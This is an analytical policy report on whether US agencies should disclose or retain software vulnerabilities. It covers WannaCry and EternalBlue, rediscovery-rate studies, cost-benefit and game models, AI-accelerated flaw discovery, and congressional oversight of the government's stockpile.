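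There is a strong case for blaming the users. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and the patch would have protected them. The health service's technology body had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it. Before the attack, it had also inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. Even an unpatched trust could have kept WannaCry out by managing its firewalls properly. The ICO's *NHS cyber attack* includes a statement by Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, that basic security practice would have prevented the attack.

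But some users had no patch to install. About 5% of the health service's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing public patches. The company released one for XP only after the attack had begun, and called this a "highly unusual step", as GeekWire reported. Some MRI scanners had XP built in, and hospitals could not update these themselves because the suppliers managed them. The hospitals could have disconnected the scanners from the network, but staff would then have had to carry results around by hand.

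Urgency also seems to speed up patching. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, two days after the attack began, 44% of family doctors' practices in England had the necessary patches. Some had probably installed them earlier, but many got them that weekend with help from their IT suppliers. This gives some support to Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, who told the Post that disclosure had worked as it should and that the failure came afterwards. The NSA warned Microsoft and Microsoft issued a patch, but no senior official told the public how serious the flaw was, which would have come close to admitting why the government knew about it.

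### Can an agency keep its tools safe?

Officials mostly concluded that the NSA should guard its exploits better. Keith Alexander, who had run the agency until 2014, described its situation as "somebody stealing you blind". Bossert agreed that the government needed to protect its tools.

The CIA also lost control of hacking material. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of CIA documents about hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of stealing them. Both agencies had strong reasons to protect this material, yet they lost control of it within about a year of each other. Exploits are hard to guard because the people who use them need access to them, and a thief can copy them without removing the originals, so the owner may not notice for months.

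An agency can also lose an exploit without a theft. In 2019 Symantec reported that a group it calls Buckeye had been using tools linked to the NSA since 31 March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers' release. Buckeye used them first against a target in Hong Kong and an hour later against an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec does not link the group to a country, but CBS News describes it as linked to China.

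Buckeye had a variant of the DoublePulsar back door, but not EternalBlue. It delivered the back door with its own exploit, which relied on two Windows flaws, one of which EternalRomance and EternalSynergy also used. Microsoft didn't patch that flaw until March 2017, so for about a year a foreign espionage group was exploiting a vulnerability that the NSA was apparently keeping secret.

Symantec could not establish how the group had done this. It thinks Buckeye may have captured the network traffic from an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from what it found. It considers a poorly secured NSA server or a rogue insider less likely on the technical evidence. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, was more cautious, writing in *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019) that the group "may have used" such a tool and had obtained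 it by unknown means.

If Symantec is right, tighter security would not have kept the tools from Buckeye, because the NSA exposed its methods by using them. This is close to what the former employee had feared, though Symantec saw no sign that Buckeye used the tools on targets in the United States. The case also makes it harder to rely on noticing when a rival knows about the same flaw. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News he was surprised that the group had used the tools undetected for so long.

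### If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2013

Retention is the failure that the VEP exists to prevent. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2013 and the company had issued a patch that year, users would have had far longer to update, as The Conversation points out. They would have had about four years before May 2017 instead of 59 days. Some hospitals are slow to patch, but few take four years, and every computer that came with a later version of Windows would already have had the fix.

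Protection for Windows XP may be the clearest benefit that earlier disclosure would have brought. Microsoft was still issuing ordinary security patches for XP in 2013 and stopped in April 2014. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2013, Microsoft would have patched XP, and the older machines that had no protection in 2017 could have had it. The NSA instead kept the flaw secret until after support ended, which left some users unable to fix it.

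The benefits would have had limits. Attackers could have worked out the flaw from a 2013 patch, and somebody might have released a worm that year. But they would have had to write their own exploit, and the NSA needed a few years to make EternalBlue reliable. The Shadow Brokers would still have had EternalRomance and EternalSynergy. Unless the NSA had disclosed those flaws too, or Microsoft had found them while fixing the first, North Korea could have built its worm around a different exploit.

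A patch would also have reduced the intelligence the NSA gathered with EternalBlue, because the exploit would then have worked only on targets that were slow to install updates. One former employee called the haul "unreal", but outsiders cannot tell how valuable it was. It may have prevented attacks or simply been stored in databases.

An early patch would probably have made WannaCry much smaller, because it depended so heavily on unpatched Windows machines. The effect on NotPetya is harder to judge. Russia already had access to Ukrainian companies through the accounting software, and the attack would still have spread to some extent through stolen passwords, without any Windows flaw. An early patch would most likely have helped the companies outside Ukraine, but it is hard to say how much.

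The timing of the leak was also lucky for the United States, so the decision to keep the flaw secret was riskier than the outcome suggests. While the NSA was using EternalBlue, the US military and many other institutions replaced the software that was most vulnerable to it. Critics asked the Post what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had published it in 2014, before those upgrades, or if Microsoft had had no patch ready.

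### Microsoft and the government disagree

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017). He wrote that technology companies had the first responsibility for such problems and that customers who did not update could not protect themselves. He also criticised governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities, citing the CIA material on WikiLeaks as well as the NSA's loss, and compared the theft of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He repeated the central demand of Microsoft's earlier proposal for a "Digital Geneva Convention", that governments report flaws to makers rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them.

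Microsoft benefits from a debate about the NSA because it draws attention away from the flawed code that Microsoft's own engineers wrote. The missile comparison is imperfect. Unlike a missile, a stolen exploit can be copied without limit, but a patch can block every copy on the computers that install it. Smith's claim that leaked exploits had "repeatedly" caused widespread damage goes further than his evidence, because the only damage he describes came from the NSA's tools.

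Officials answered that an intelligence agency cannot do its work without such flaws. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, compared disclosing every flaw to unilateral disarmament, as Rob Joyce later did. This is a good reply to Smith's proposal but a weaker defence of keeping EternalBlue, since the NSA could have disclosed the flaw it exploited and kept others secret.

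At the December briefing, a reporter asked Bossert how far the NSA was to blame for WannaCry. "No, not at all," he replied. He said the United States used its exploits carefully, while North Korea had taken a vulnerability, turned it into a weapon and released it recklessly. North Korea is guilty of the attack, but an agency that stores exploits carelessly also contributes to the attacks made with them. Officials can ask whether a different decision would have reduced the harm and still hold the attackers responsible.

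Bossert added that Smith had changed his view now that the government had published its process in a charter the month before. Openness about how agencies weigh their interests addresses one of Microsoft's complaints, but it does not make a retained exploit harder to steal.

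## When is keeping a flaw worth the risk that someone else finds it?

Keeping a flaw secret makes sense if its yearly value to the government is greater than the damage the secrecy can be expected to cause. The following rule expresses this. It is only an illustration, and no agency is known to use it:

Retain only if V > (r + t) × H

V is the value of using the flaw for a year. H is the harm that attackers could do with it and that a patch would have prevented. r is the yearly chance that a hostile party finds the same flaw independently (rediscovery), and t is the yearly chance that someone steals the exploit, as happened with EternalBlue.

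Suppose the file-sharing flaw gives the NSA intelligence worth $20 million a year, and a criminal group with the same flaw would do $500 million of damage to hospitals and companies. If the chance of rediscovery is 5.7% a year, which is one published estimate, and the chance of theft is 1%, which is a guess, then the expected harm is 6.7% of $500 million, or $33.5 million a year. That is more than the intelligence is worth, so the agency should disclose the flaw.

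If the agency counts only the $50 million in damage to the military and intelligence networks it has to defend, the expected harm falls to $3.35 million a year, and keeping the flaw seems well worth it. The flaw is just as dangerous, but most of the harm falls on others. With these numbers, an agency that counts less than about 60% of the harm will keep a flaw that the country as a whole should want patched. The VEP addresses this by giving board seats to departments that bear more of the harm, but nobody on the board represents foreign organizations, such as a hospital in Britain.

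The rule greatly simplifies the real decision. Nobody can reliably put a dollar value on early warning of an attack, and the harm could be almost nothing or enormous. If H were $10 billion, the usual estimate for NotPetya, the intelligence would have to be worth $670 million a year. The rule also treats each flaw separately, but a thief who gets into an agency's collection may take dozens of exploits at once. Researchers have managed to measure only the rediscovery term, at least roughly.

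### What RAND found in a private collection

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, studied 207 exploits that a private group of developers had built up between 2002 and 2016. They called the group BUSBY to hide its identity. Such access is rare because most people who hold zero-days don't share them with researchers.

For each exploit, they checked whether the underlying flaw had become public. By March 2016, about 40% had, including eight that BUSBY disclosed itself. Another 38% were still not public. The rest were harder to classify, in some cases because the maker had rewritten the code and removed the flaw without noticing it.

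To get a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart divided the period into 365-day windows. In each window they dropped the flaws that had already become public and calculated what share of the rest then became public. The median was 5.76%, which they report as about 5.7%. With 90-day windows it was 0.87%, and with a single 14-year window it was 40%, so a rediscovery rate means little without a stated time period. Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, made the same point. The rate also varied a lot between windows, with a standard deviation larger than the median.

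They also ran a survival analysis on the 127 exploits with a known discovery date and a clear status. Medical researchers use this method to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of the study. Half of the exploits became public within 5.07 years, and the average life expectancy was 6.9 years.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 5.7% figure. At a loss of 5.7% a year, only about 25% of the flaws would be public after five years, but the survival analysis puts the share at about half. An average life of 6.9 years, with the constant risk that Ablon and Bogart assumed, implies a loss of about 13.5% a year. Part of the gap probably arises because the survival analysis leaves out flaws with an unclear status, so known discoveries make up a larger share of the total. A median across windows also gives little weight to the occasional bad year.

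The survival analysis seems more useful to an official deciding whether to keep a new flaw secret, because it follows each flaw from the day BUSBY found it. It also shows that the early period is risky, since a quarter of the flaws were public within about 18 months, equivalent to roughly 17% a year.

Ablon and Bogart tested whether features such as the type of flaw, the operating system or whether the source code was open would predict that a flaw stays secret for a long time. None made a statistically significant difference. The sample was small, so real differences may exist, but the board can't use this data to pick out the flaws that will stay secret.

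A bigger limitation for this purpose is that the study measures only how often the public found flaws a private group already had. It would not count a foreign agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet, so the true rate of rediscovery could be higher. But many of the public finders were presumably researchers who reported the flaw and got it patched. That ended the exploit's usefulness without harming anyone, so using the whole rate as r exaggerates the danger.

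Ablon and Bogart acknowledged that the overlap between two opposing groups might be higher than they had measured if both sides use similar techniques to look for similar flaws. It might also be lower, because a group with a few working exploits for a target has little reason to look for more. If a hostile group finds the flaw, it doesn't need long to use it. BUSBY's median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days.

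### Why another study found a higher rate

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate the same year, based on about 4,300 vulnerabilities. According to *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, a post on Schneier's blog, at least two parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of the flaws within a year. The rate generally rose over the eight years of data and reached 19.6% in 2016. The researchers thought it was even higher for some kinds of software.

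Much of this rediscovery happened quickly. For Android, Google's phone operating system, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days, 20% within 90 days and just above 21% within 120 days. Makers tend to patch reported flaws within about three months, and people stop reporting a flaw once it is gone, so the slowdown after 90 days doesn't show that a flaw that has survived that long is fairly safe. A flaw that an agency keeps secret stays in the product, where others can still find it.

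The studies' results differ mostly because they looked at different flaws and finders. Herr and his colleagues counted cases where more than one party found the same flaw in widely used products such as Chrome and Android. Many people search these products, often with the same automated tools and hoping for a reward. BUSBY's developers wanted flaws that would last, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that private developers may use different techniques from public bug hunters and so find different flaws. An agency's collection probably looks more like BUSBY's, which is a reason to prefer the RAND data, though they cover only one group's collection.

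Earlier estimates also varied by product, so a single rate for all flaws is a rough guide at best. One 2015 model that Ablon and Bogart cite put the overlap at 9% for software that had not been tested for security and 0.08% for more secure software.

### What the rates mean over five years

If the chance of rediscovery is p each year, the chance that nobody finds the flaw for five years is (1−p)^5, so the chance that somebody does is 1−(1−p)^5. The table applies this formula to each estimate of p. The last column gives the amount of harm above which the agency should disclose the file-sharing flaw, still assuming that it is worth $20 million a year and has a 1% chance of theft.

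| Chance of rediscovery per year | Basis | Chance within five years | Disclose if harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, yearly windows | 25% | $299 million |
| 13.5% | Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | 52% | $138 million |
| 15% | Schneier on Security, low end | 56% | $125 million |
| 20% | Schneier on Security, high end | 67% | $95 million |

The choice between studies of rediscovery rates can change the decision about a flaw that would cause $200 million of harm, but not about one that would cause $50 million or $1 billion. For the most dangerous flaws, an honest estimate of the harm therefore matters more than the argument over rediscovery rates.

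The calculation assumes that the yearly risk and H stay constant, but both are likely to change. A program can become more popular, which attracts more bug hunters and puts more users at risk. The board therefore has good reason to repeat the calculation at each annual review instead of renewing its earlier decision.

Herr and his colleagues combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA uses, and suggested that rediscovery of secret US flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. If so, the government could have prevented a large share of these attacks by disclosing the flaws. The claim depends heavily on the NSA estimate, which is much less certain than the rediscovery rates.

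### When rivals also stockpile

The rule so far includes other countries as a fixed risk, but they face the same choice. Tyler Moore, Allan Friedman and Ariel Procaccia modelled this as a game in which rival states each decide whether to stockpile flaws or disclose them. A small version of this game, with invented payoffs, shows the basic problem.

Suppose the United States and a rival run the same software, and each finds its own flaws in it. A country gains 3 points if it can attack the other and loses 5 if the other can attack it. In each cell, the first number is the American result and the second is the rival's.

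| | Rival discloses | Rival stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| United States discloses | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| United States stockpiles | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If the rival discloses, the United States gets 3 by stockpiling and 0 by disclosing. If the rival stockpiles, the United States gets −2 by stockpiling and −5 by disclosing. Stockpiling is better in both cases, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore stockpile and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if they both disclosed. An agreement to disclose would help them, but neither could check that the other was keeping it, because inspectors cannot count flaws that are kept secret.

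This result depends on the two sides holding different flaws. If they share some, American disclosure also deprives the rival of those flaws. With these payoffs, disclosing becomes the better response to a stockpiling rival once it would remove more than 60% of the rival's flaws. A high rate of rediscovery therefore weakens the case for stockpiling, even for a government that cares only about its own security. Neither of the 2017 studies measured the overlap between two governments' collections, so nobody outside those governments knows whether it exceeds 60%.

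The game also leaves out everyone else who uses the software. When two states leave a flaw open, companies and hospitals in third countries are exposed too, and neither state's payoff includes that risk.

### The case against disclosing everything

Defenders of retention include Ledgett, the former NSA deputy director; Dave Aitel, who worked for the NSA; and Matt Tait, who worked for its British counterpart, GCHQ. One common argument is that most attacks use flaws that are already public, so disclosing the government's zero-days would do little for ordinary users.

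Most attacks probably use known flaws. Ablon and Bogart accept that many, perhaps most, uses of exploits involve such flaws, and the number of attacks on a flaw can rise by several orders of magnitude after it becomes public. But counting attacks by type of flaw can hide an agency's role in them. WannaCry counts as an attack on a known flaw, even though it relied on an exploit the NSA had lost. Such a count also gives a worm that shuts down hospitals the same weight as a failed attempt on one laptop.

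Another argument for keeping flaws is that rivals will keep theirs whatever the United States does. The game supports keeping a flaw when the overlap is small, because disclosing it would then give up a capability for little protection. Ledgett's comparison with unilateral disarmament is therefore reasonable up to a point. But a country can deter an attack by showing that it has missiles, and it can't do the same with a zero-day, because describing the flaw would let the other side fix it. So keeping a flaw helps with spying and attack, but it doesn't stop a rival from using its own.

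Disclosure can also expose operations. Once a maker publishes a patch, a target can search its old records for signs that someone used the flaw. It may then discover what an agency took and recognize the same methods elsewhere on its network. Outsiders tend to underrate this damage, but keeping the flaw secret mostly postpones it, because flaws eventually become public, after an average of 6.9 years in BUSBY's case. The damage is also much smaller for an exploit that nobody has used. One team told Ablon and Bogart that 99% of its exploits went to customers, but another put its share closer to 50%, so at least some collections contain exploits that an owner could disclose without revealing any operation.

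Ablon and Bogart also consider how many flaws a product contains. Keeping a flaw can look reasonable whether the number is large or small. If there are a great many, patching one gives users only modest protection, because an attacker can find another. If flaws are rare and hard to find, a rival is unlikely to find the same one. But a flaw is also worth less to keep when the product has many, because the agency can replace it.

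Ablon and Bogart suggest that because exploits last so long, an attacker may need only a few spares for each product and could report similar flaws to the maker. But researchers tend to search code where someone has just found a flaw, so disclosing one could lead them to another that the agency meant to keep. The agency would have to disclose flaws that are far enough in the code from the ones it keeps.

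Aitel and Tait also doubted that a committee could weigh all this. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* quotes their view that the VEP is "ill-equipped" to settle such a "miasma of technical and operational dilemmas". They have a point, since most of the terms in the rule are guesses. But somebody has to make those guesses, and the agency that wants the exploit is the most likely to overlook the harm to others. Lawfare makes a better argument for retention, which is that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. Whether those conditions hold today depends on how much AI has changed the odds.

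### More flaws found, and more zero-days in use

The 2017 studies describe a period when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person a long time. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. According to the group's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), makers and researchers published 5,045 CVEs, the standard public records of individual vulnerabilities, in January 2026 and 10,740 in August.

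Attackers exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Even so, Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11. Google's analysts thought most of the growth came from n-days, possibly because attackers were using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits.

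These figures make a higher rediscovery rate more likely, but they don't measure rediscovery, so they can't show how much higher the rate is. Twice as many disclosures could mean that people are finding the same flaws sooner, or that they are finding many flaws that nobody would otherwise have found. In the second case, the chance that someone finds a particular secret flaw might have risen only a little. The zero-day figures, like Google's earlier ones, cover only detected attacks.

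They do bear on H, the harm term. Half of the flaws that AI probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The analysts thought this largely reflected where researchers had pointed their AI systems. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Fast exploitation reduces the benefit of disclosure for users who patch slowly, which slightly favors retention.

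### Eleven reports of one bug

There is more direct evidence of rediscovery, but it is anecdotal. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, in April 2026 reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store for free. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A staff member who sorted the reports told him that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports tend to arrive within days.

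Eleven people found the same flaw, so this is rediscovery in the strict sense, but the case doesn't show how often rediscovery happens. Anand chose it because it was striking, and nobody knows how many other flaws had only one finder that month. A mistake in an online checkout may also be much easier to find than the flaws an intelligence agency wants.

His example from Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, is closer to what agencies look for. In late April a team published Copy Fail, a flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan. The flaw gave attackers full control of nearly every version of Linux released since 2017. About a week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim arranged to give Linux suppliers five days to prepare patches for another flaw, Dirty Frag, but other people published the same class of flaw within hours, before any supplier had a patch ready.

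"The same class" may not mean exactly the same flaw. Copy Fail's publication may also have drawn researchers to similar code, so the swarming that Ablon and Bogart describe could explain part of the coincidence. Copy Fail's age is perhaps more troubling for anyone holding secret flaws. An agency that had found it in 2018 could have cited eight quiet years as evidence that nobody else would, but that evidence would have meant little once a tool could find the flaw in an hour.

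### The Glasswing study

The most careful evidence on AI comes from Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was much better at finding and exploiting flaws than any publicly available one, and the firms could use it to defend their own products and open-source software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used the launch to estimate the effect of access to such a model.

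Mosk compared the change at 13 Glasswing firms, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with the change at 267 Chinese firms between October 2025 and September 2026. Anthropic's rules barred the Chinese firms from the model throughout. Mosk needed the second group because other AI tools were also improving, so changes at the Glasswing firms after April could not be credited to the model alone. If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the difference in their growth shows the effect of access. That assumption is plausible because the groups' trends did not differ significantly before the Glasswing firms got the model, and the same comparison with a pretend launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

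Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or around 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. The increase was largest for high-impact flaws, and it included mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing checks on who may see a file. Flaws that the firms found themselves rose from about four per firm each month to 32.

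The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The Chinese firms used for comparison are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. When Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the increase was only about 40%. That comparison had to stop in May because some of those firms may have got the model in June. The counts may also miss many of the flaws found with the model. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them.

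Mosk measured disclosure and exploitation, but not how often two parties found the same flaw, and he could not know which of the new discoveries a government already held. His closest evidence is about outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code. After the launch, they reported 57% fewer flaws there and more in other companies' products, as one would expect if the firms' own teams were finding the same flaws first. But some of the decline may have started before the launch, and the researchers could have moved because they expected more competition.

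If a retained flaw is as likely as any other to be among the extra discoveries, a 120% increase in discoveries would raise a 5.7% yearly rate to roughly 12.5%. The chance of discovery within five years would rise from 25% to roughly 49%. With a starting yearly rate of 20%, the yearly rate would rise to 44% and the five-year chance to roughly 94%. Treating retained flaws as equally likely to be found is a strong assumption, because agencies may hold flaws that are unusually hard to find. The estimate also applies only to products whose makers have such a model.

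### Who finds the flaw first

The risk depends heavily on whether the second finder is the software's maker or an attacker. If Microsoft finds a flaw that the NSA is keeping, Microsoft patches it, and the NSA loses a tool without anyone being hurt. The attackers in Mosk's study did not have Mythos Preview, so his results apply mostly to cases where defenders get the better tools first.

Mosk's figures on attacks are encouraging but weak, and he calls the decline they show suggestive. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure started at 1.4% and fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The share fell because the firms were disclosing many more flaws that attackers weren't using. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. If the new tools were taking flaws away from attackers, the number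 of zero-days should eventually fall. It had not fallen within six months, but attackers had probably developed most of those zero-days before the launch, and the firms had only about four a month, so even a large drop would be hard to see.

When makers find flaws faster, an agency's exploits stay useful for less time, but users are also exposed for less time. Keeping a flaw does less damage if the maker finds it after two months rather than five years. Faster discovery by attackers raises r directly. If agencies can use similar models to replace lost exploits cheaply, each exploit also becomes less valuable to keep. On balance, these changes favor using a flaw briefly and then disclosing it, with reviews more than once a year. Nobody has yet repeated the RAND study with flaws found since these models appeared, so the board would largely be guessing at the new review interval.

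## How many flaws does the government keep, and can outsiders check?

Nobody outside the US government knows how many flaws it keeps. The best-known estimate, from 2016, is that the stockpile is in the dozens, but it relies on the NSA's own claim to have disclosed about 91% of the flaws it reviewed. The first official count covers a single year and shows that the government disclosed 39 flaws, but it omits the number kept.

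### What the 91% covers

The figure comes from *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise*, an infographic the NSA published in October 2015. It covers flaws that had gone through the NSA's internal review, in products made or used in the United States. The agency didn't say how many flaws it counted, and it described the period only as "historically". The figure also leaves out flaws held by the FBI and the CIA. EFF thought the claim needed several caveats.

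The other 9% included both flaws the NSA kept for national security and flaws that makers had fixed before the agency told them, so the share it deliberately kept was probably below 9%. But according to Healey (2016), a senior NSA official explained in October 2016 that the retained share excluded trivial flaws and flaws in software that the maker no longer updated. By that rule, a flaw found in Windows XP after Microsoft ended support in April 2014 might not have counted, although British hospitals still ran XP in 2017.

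Other officials have given similar rates. Pindrop reported that Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, put the share of flaws disclosed at "around 90 percent, or a little better". *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) cites testimony by an NSA director that the government discloses around 93%. In a 2015 Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, an administration official said the share had not changed much since the National Security Council took over the process. That could mean the NSA was already disclosing most flaws, or that the new review made little difference.

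### Where the estimate of "dozens" comes from

After six months of research, Healey and graduate students at Columbia University estimated in a report that the government kept dozens of flaws a year before the White House revived the VEP in 2014, and fewer than ten a year afterwards. They estimated that it held dozens in total in 2016, and found it difficult to reach a number much above 50 or 60. They had high confidence in the figure of fewer than ten and moderate confidence in the other two estimates. The total excludes flaws in weapons systems, flaws in foreign products such as Chinese firewalls, and exploits for flaws that are already public.

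Healey's estimate for the years before 2014 started with a leaked NSA budget that set aside $25.1 million to buy vulnerabilities. At $100,000 each, the money would buy about 250. He assumed the agency disclosed 91% of these and kept about 25. He then tripled the result to allow for flaws that other agencies bought or that the government found itself, which gave 75 a year. With higher prices, which he considered more realistic, he got about 15.

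The 91% disclosure rate is the weak step in this estimate, because the NSA claimed it for everything it reviewed, and an agency is presumably less willing to disclose a flaw it has just paid $100,000 for. If the NSA had kept every flaw it bought in American or allied commercial products, the same method would give roughly 130 to 750 kept flaws a year.

The evidence for the later period is better. According to a leaked White House figure, the government kept about two of the roughly 100 flaws it reviewed in one year, probably 2015. A former NSC official who had worked on the process later cited the same number, which makes it more credible, but it covers only flaws that went through the review. According to Healey, researchers caught only 40 to 54 zero-days in use in 2015, and would have caught far more if the United States and its rivals had each been keeping dozens or hundreds. This evidence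 is weaker because it depends on attackers getting caught.

To estimate the total from yearly additions, Healey assumed that half of all unused flaws become useless within about 12 months. A few months later, Ablon and Bogart reported an average life of 6.9 years for the exploits in their private collection. A stockpile eventually settles at the yearly additions multiplied by a flaw's average life, so an agency that adds 36 flaws a year would hold about 52 with Healey's half-life and about 250 with Ablon and Bogart's average. The second number is probably too high, because Healey also allowed for flaws that the government uses up in its own operations. If the government keeps only eight flaws a year, even the longer life gives a stockpile of about 55. "Dozens" is therefore a reasonable estimate if Healey is right about the yearly additions, but the total could be several times larger if he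 is wrong.

### The count for 2023

The first official number appeared in the last weeks of the Biden administration, when Senator Ron Wyden published the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to the makers of the affected products or to the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered.

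Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the board had presumably voted at least once to keep those ten secret. ODNI did not say how long agencies had held them or why the board changed its mind. If someone else had begun exploiting the flaws, that would be useful evidence about rediscovery, which outsiders have so far had to estimate from other people's collections of flaws.

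The count alone doesn't give the disclosure rate, which also depends on how many new flaws agencies submitted that year. If they disclosed 29, the rate would be about 91% with 32 submissions and 29% with 100.

If agencies disclose ten older flaws from the stockpile every year, as they did in 2023, they must add at least ten a year to keep it from shrinking. Healey had estimated that they add fewer than ten. Either the board was clearing out old holdings in 2023 or agencies had been keeping more flaws than he thought, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which.

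ODNI was also supposed to report how many of the disclosed flaws makers were known to have patched. It said the number was unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect this information. That answer is odd, since the charter requires an agency that discloses a flaw to follow up on what the maker does.

### How a 91% rate could go with 500 secret flaws

In an invented example, an agency reviews 100 flaws a year and discloses 91. It keeps the other nine, which last 6.9 years on average. It uses 60 of the 91 for two years before telling the makers. It also buys 50 flaws a year under agreements that exempt them from review, which also last 6.9 years on average. The agency's 91% disclosure rate would not reflect the two-year delays, the exempt purchases, or how long the undisclosed flaws last.

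| Type of flaw | Added per year | Average time held | Number held at once | Treatment in the 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept after review | 9 | 6.9 years | 62 | Counts as retained |
| Used first, then disclosed | 60 | 2 years | 120 | Counts as disclosed |
| Exempt from review | 50 | 6.9 years | 345 | Not counted |

The agency would hold 527 flaws at any one time, and its claim to disclose 91% would be accurate.

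Some evidence supports the second row. Current and former officials told Reuters that the NSA often uses flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them (The Japan Times, 2015). Chickowski (2015) noted in *NSA Discloses 91 Percent Of Vulns It Finds, But How Quickly?* that the agency would not say how long disclosure takes. Even the flaw behind EternalBlue, which the NSA reportedly used for more than five years, would presumably have counted as disclosed once the agency warned Microsoft.

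The rate also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a catastrophic one. If each of the 91 disclosed flaws could cause $1 million of damage and each of the nine retained ones $500 million, the agency would have removed only 2% of the potential damage. In Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015), Chaouki Bekrar, whose company Zerodium pays researchers for zero-days, noted that some flaws are more critical than others. The retained flaws are probably worse than average, because a flaw that gives control of many computers is both more useful to spies and more dangerous to everyone else.

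The real numbers may be much more reassuring, which would be equally consistent with the 91% figure. The NSA may use few flaws before disclosing them, and many of the exempt flaws may be in foreign military equipment that American hospitals don't use.

### What the checks have produced

In May 2017, members of both chambers of Congress introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the process into law, made Homeland Security the chair of the review board, and required reports from an inspector general. Neither version got out of committee, according to Gaudion, and Congress later passed only reporting requirements.

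Those requirements are now in section 3316a of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Every year the Director of National Intelligence must give the House and Senate intelligence committees a classified report on the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review, the number they disclosed, and the number they excluded from review, by category. The report's unclassified appendix need only include the number disclosed and the number known to have been patched. A March 2022 amendment requires the director to publish the appendix.

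Judging by what the government has made public, compliance has been poor. Gaudion could not find any of the appendices when she finished her article in April 2024, two years after the amendment. When Zero Day wrote about the 2023 appendix, it was still the only one the government had released. The law calls for a report each calendar year on the year before, so the report on 2024 was due by the end of 2025 and the one on 2025 is due by the end of 2026. The director may skip a report if the VEP's own annual report has already given Congress the same information.

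The committees know more than the public does. They can subtract the number of flaws disclosed from the number submitted to estimate roughly how many the board kept that year. But the law does not require the director to tell them how many flaws the government holds in total, how old or severe they are, or how the agencies voted. When Zero Day asked whether the classified reports allow proper oversight, Wyden's office said they do not. An aide added that the public doesn't know how often "offensive agencies" outvote "defensive agencies".

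Intelligence agencies must also tell the committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit. This could become important because the published rates date from years when the White House favored disclosure. Healey told Zero Day he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep a flaw unless there is a reason to disclose it. The law doesn't require public notice of such a change.

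Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can examine classified records that outsiders cannot see. Early versions of the intelligence bill for 2018 would have ordered the intelligence community's inspector general to review how agencies decide whether to disclose or keep flaws, but Congress dropped the provision before the bill became law. The inspector general can still start an audit without being asked. The heads of national security agencies can block inspectors general from working on sensitive subjects, though Gaudion finds that they rarely do. She thinks the intelligence community's inspector general is better placed than Congress to check the stockpile, partly because few congressional staff have the technical training, and in 2024 she was still urging that office to conduct an audit.

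Freedom-of-information suits have revealed the government's rules for handling flaws but not how many it keeps. EFF's suit, for example, produced most of the 2010 policy. Outsiders have relied heavily on leaks for numbers, including the NSA's budget for buying flaws and the figure of two flaws kept out of 100.

### Why keep the total secret?

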